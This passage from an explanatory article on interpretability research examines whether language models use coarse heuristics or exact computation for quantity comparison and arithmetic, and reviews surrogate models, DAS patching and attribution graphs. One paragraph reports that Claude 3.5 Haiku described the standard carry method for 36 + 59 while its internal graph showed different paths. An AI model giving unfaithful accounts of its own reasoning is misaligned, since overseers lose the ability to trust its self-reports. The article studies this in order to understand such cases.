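where r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers, s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units, and the logarithms are to base 10. The first quantity is larger if M is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, M is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

All the models made more mistakes as M approached zero. In one test, accuracy was 100% when M was between 1 and 2 away from zero in either direction, but only 75% to 79% when it was within 0.2 of zero, where the larger quantity is at most 1.6 times the smaller. This pattern alone does not indicate a heuristic, because an exact method with some noise would also fail on close pairs.

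Sasaki and colleagues therefore tried to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer over the other. They measured the preference as the difference between the two answers' average log-probability per token. Their simple formulas, called surrogate models, each used a different set of cues. They fitted each formula to 20,000 comparisons and tested it on 5,000 new ones. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. The score, R², is the share of the variation in preference that a formula predicts, with a maximum of 1.

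| Cues in the formula | R², all pairs | R², close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities converted to one scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact difference in numbers, exact difference in units | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Whether each difference exceeds certain thresholds | 0.836 | 0.749 |
| All heuristic cues | 0.886 | 0.687 |

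The coarse cues predict the preference much better than the exact ones, especially on close pairs. When the units in a close pair differ, the larger number always comes with the smaller unit, so the two cues conflict. The formula gives each cue a fixed weight, so it can predict these cases well only if the model leans fairly consistently towards one cue.

The result for all pairs is less secure. The quantity margin became the best predictor for all pairs when the researchers put each cue through an S-shaped curve, which made large differences count for little more than moderate ones. It still predicted close pairs poorly, and the number and unit differences did far better there. Cues based on the first digit or the digit count had an R² of at most 0.186 on close pairs, so the effect does not come simply from the length of the numbers.

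The researchers then used DAS to test whether the model uses the differences between the numbers and between the units. They took the difference in numbers from one input and the difference in units from another, and patched both into a third. The causal model chooses the first quantity if the two differences add up to more than zero. The effect was strongest at the last token of the second unit. The table gives the average IIA there (guessing would give 50%) over layers 18, 20 and 22 of Qwen3-4B-Base, using the same inputs for each hypothesis.

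| Variables in the causal model | IIA |
|---|---|
| Difference in numbers, difference in units | 89.1% |
| Both quantities on one scale | 80.8% |
| Difference in numbers, each unit separately | 80.5% |
| Both numbers and both units separately | 77.7% |

In separate control experiments, random directions gave about 50%, as did swapping the roles of the two sets of directions. The match therefore depends on what DAS learned about the trained model. The hypotheses ranked in the same order when the researchers varied the number of directions, and the leading hypothesis stayed ahead with other random seeds for DAS. The other models and unit systems gave similar results.

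The DAS result supports the separation of numbers from units, but it does not show that the model relies on a heuristic. The winning causal model adds the exact differences, and their sum, M, always gives the right answer. A language model could match this causal model perfectly while running a general algorithm. The evidence for coarse cues comes from the surrogate models, which describe the language model's output rather than its computation.

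Sasaki and colleagues warn that heuristic and exact computation may coexist in the same model. Their methods rank the explanations they tried, and they do not claim to rule out exact computation. Researchers could measure how much exact information a model has by making a simple change to the inputs. For example, if a model is comparing 110 cm with a slightly greater length in another unit, replacing 110 cm with 130 cm can reverse the right answer without changing which number or which unit is larger. A model that used only those two cues would give the same answer to both questions, so it would average 50% on such questions. The models' accuracy of 75% to 79% on comparisons of close quantities suggests that they have finer information, though comparisons that share a unit may account for part of that accuracy.

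The findings apply to models that answer immediately. The researchers also looked at a few written solutions by Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a reasoning model. It often converted the units explicitly, but on an easy pair it also wrote that one quantity was "way larger".

### What the tests leave out

Researchers often look for a circuit using only inputs that the model gets right. Nikankin and colleagues did this to keep noise out of their arithmetic circuits, and they also trained and tested their probes only on correct answers. This selection makes every part of a mechanism look more reliable than it is. In the chess example, it would exclude the long lists on which the model gets the colour right but the square wrong, which provided the first evidence of a mixture. Repeating the analysis on inputs that the model gets wrong would help show which part failed.

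Researchers also choose the categories, as Nikankin and colleagues did with their types of arithmetic rule. The 9% of important neurons that matched no rule may follow patterns that nobody thought to include. Surrogate models and DAS have the same weakness because they can only compare hypotheses that someone has written down.

Attribution graphs depend less on prior guesses because they start from features that a substitute model has learned. But they do not explain attention, which is sometimes the crucial step. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, its graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but did not show how the model had recognised the right year. The graphs also leave some of the model's activity unexplained and include only active features, so they can miss a feature whose suppression affected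 the answer. The model may therefore use other paths besides the two in the graph for 36 + 59.

Asking a model how it reached an answer may also fail to reveal a mixture, because the model may describe only the standard method. The researchers who traced 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku also asked it how it had reached 95. The model answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But its graph for the sum in that conversation contained the same two paths as before. The researchers suggest that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do addition in a different way. This is one example from a 2024 model, so it does not show how often the explanations of newer models are wrong.

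### Larger models and unknown heuristics

Researchers have used some of these tests on fairly large open models. Nikankin and colleagues analysed arithmetic rules in Llama 3 70B, and Sasaki and colleagues ran DAS on Olmo 3 32B. Outsiders can usually only score the answers of closed commercial models, as Bie and colleagues did with long sums. The developers of these models could run all five tests. However, Sasaki and colleagues note that a model that reasons at length may spread the relevant information over many generated tokens, which makes it less clear where to probe or patch.

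Researchers found nearly all the documented mixtures because they already suspected a feature, such as parity or the last digit. Rai and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence on prior suspicions. Their method estimates how much each connection in the model contributes to the answer for each input. It then groups inputs with similar patterns of contributions, without using labels, and looks for a separate circuit for each group. On a mixture of two tasks in the smallest GPT-2, it formed seven groups, each containing inputs from only one task.

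The method was less successful within a single task. It separated the two variants in all seven pairs where each variant's circuit had failed on the other variant. In four of those pairs, different circuits clearly explained different variants. Random grouping produced a boundary of this kind in two of the seven. For the other pairs, the method did not consistently do better than random grouping. The researchers also set the number of groups within a task, which nobody would know in practice.

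When a model uses a mixture on every input, grouping inputs cannot find it, and the pattern of errors may be a better starting point. If a task has a limited number of possible answers, a researcher could record which answers the model confuses with each other on inputs that are too hard for it. In the chess example, a table of these confusions would separate the 64 squares into two blocks of 32, because the model confuses squares only with others of the same colour. These blocks are the candidate sets, and the researcher could find them without thinking of colour beforehand.

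Such a search would need inputs on which the completing step fails but the narrowing step still works. It would also have to confirm every candidate by patching or ablation on new inputs, because a search through thousands of features will find some that fit by chance. Trying the method first on models with a planted mixture, like Makou and colleagues' models with two rules, would show how often it misses a mixture. Open-ended text is harder to search this way because it has no fixed list of answers to sort into blocks.
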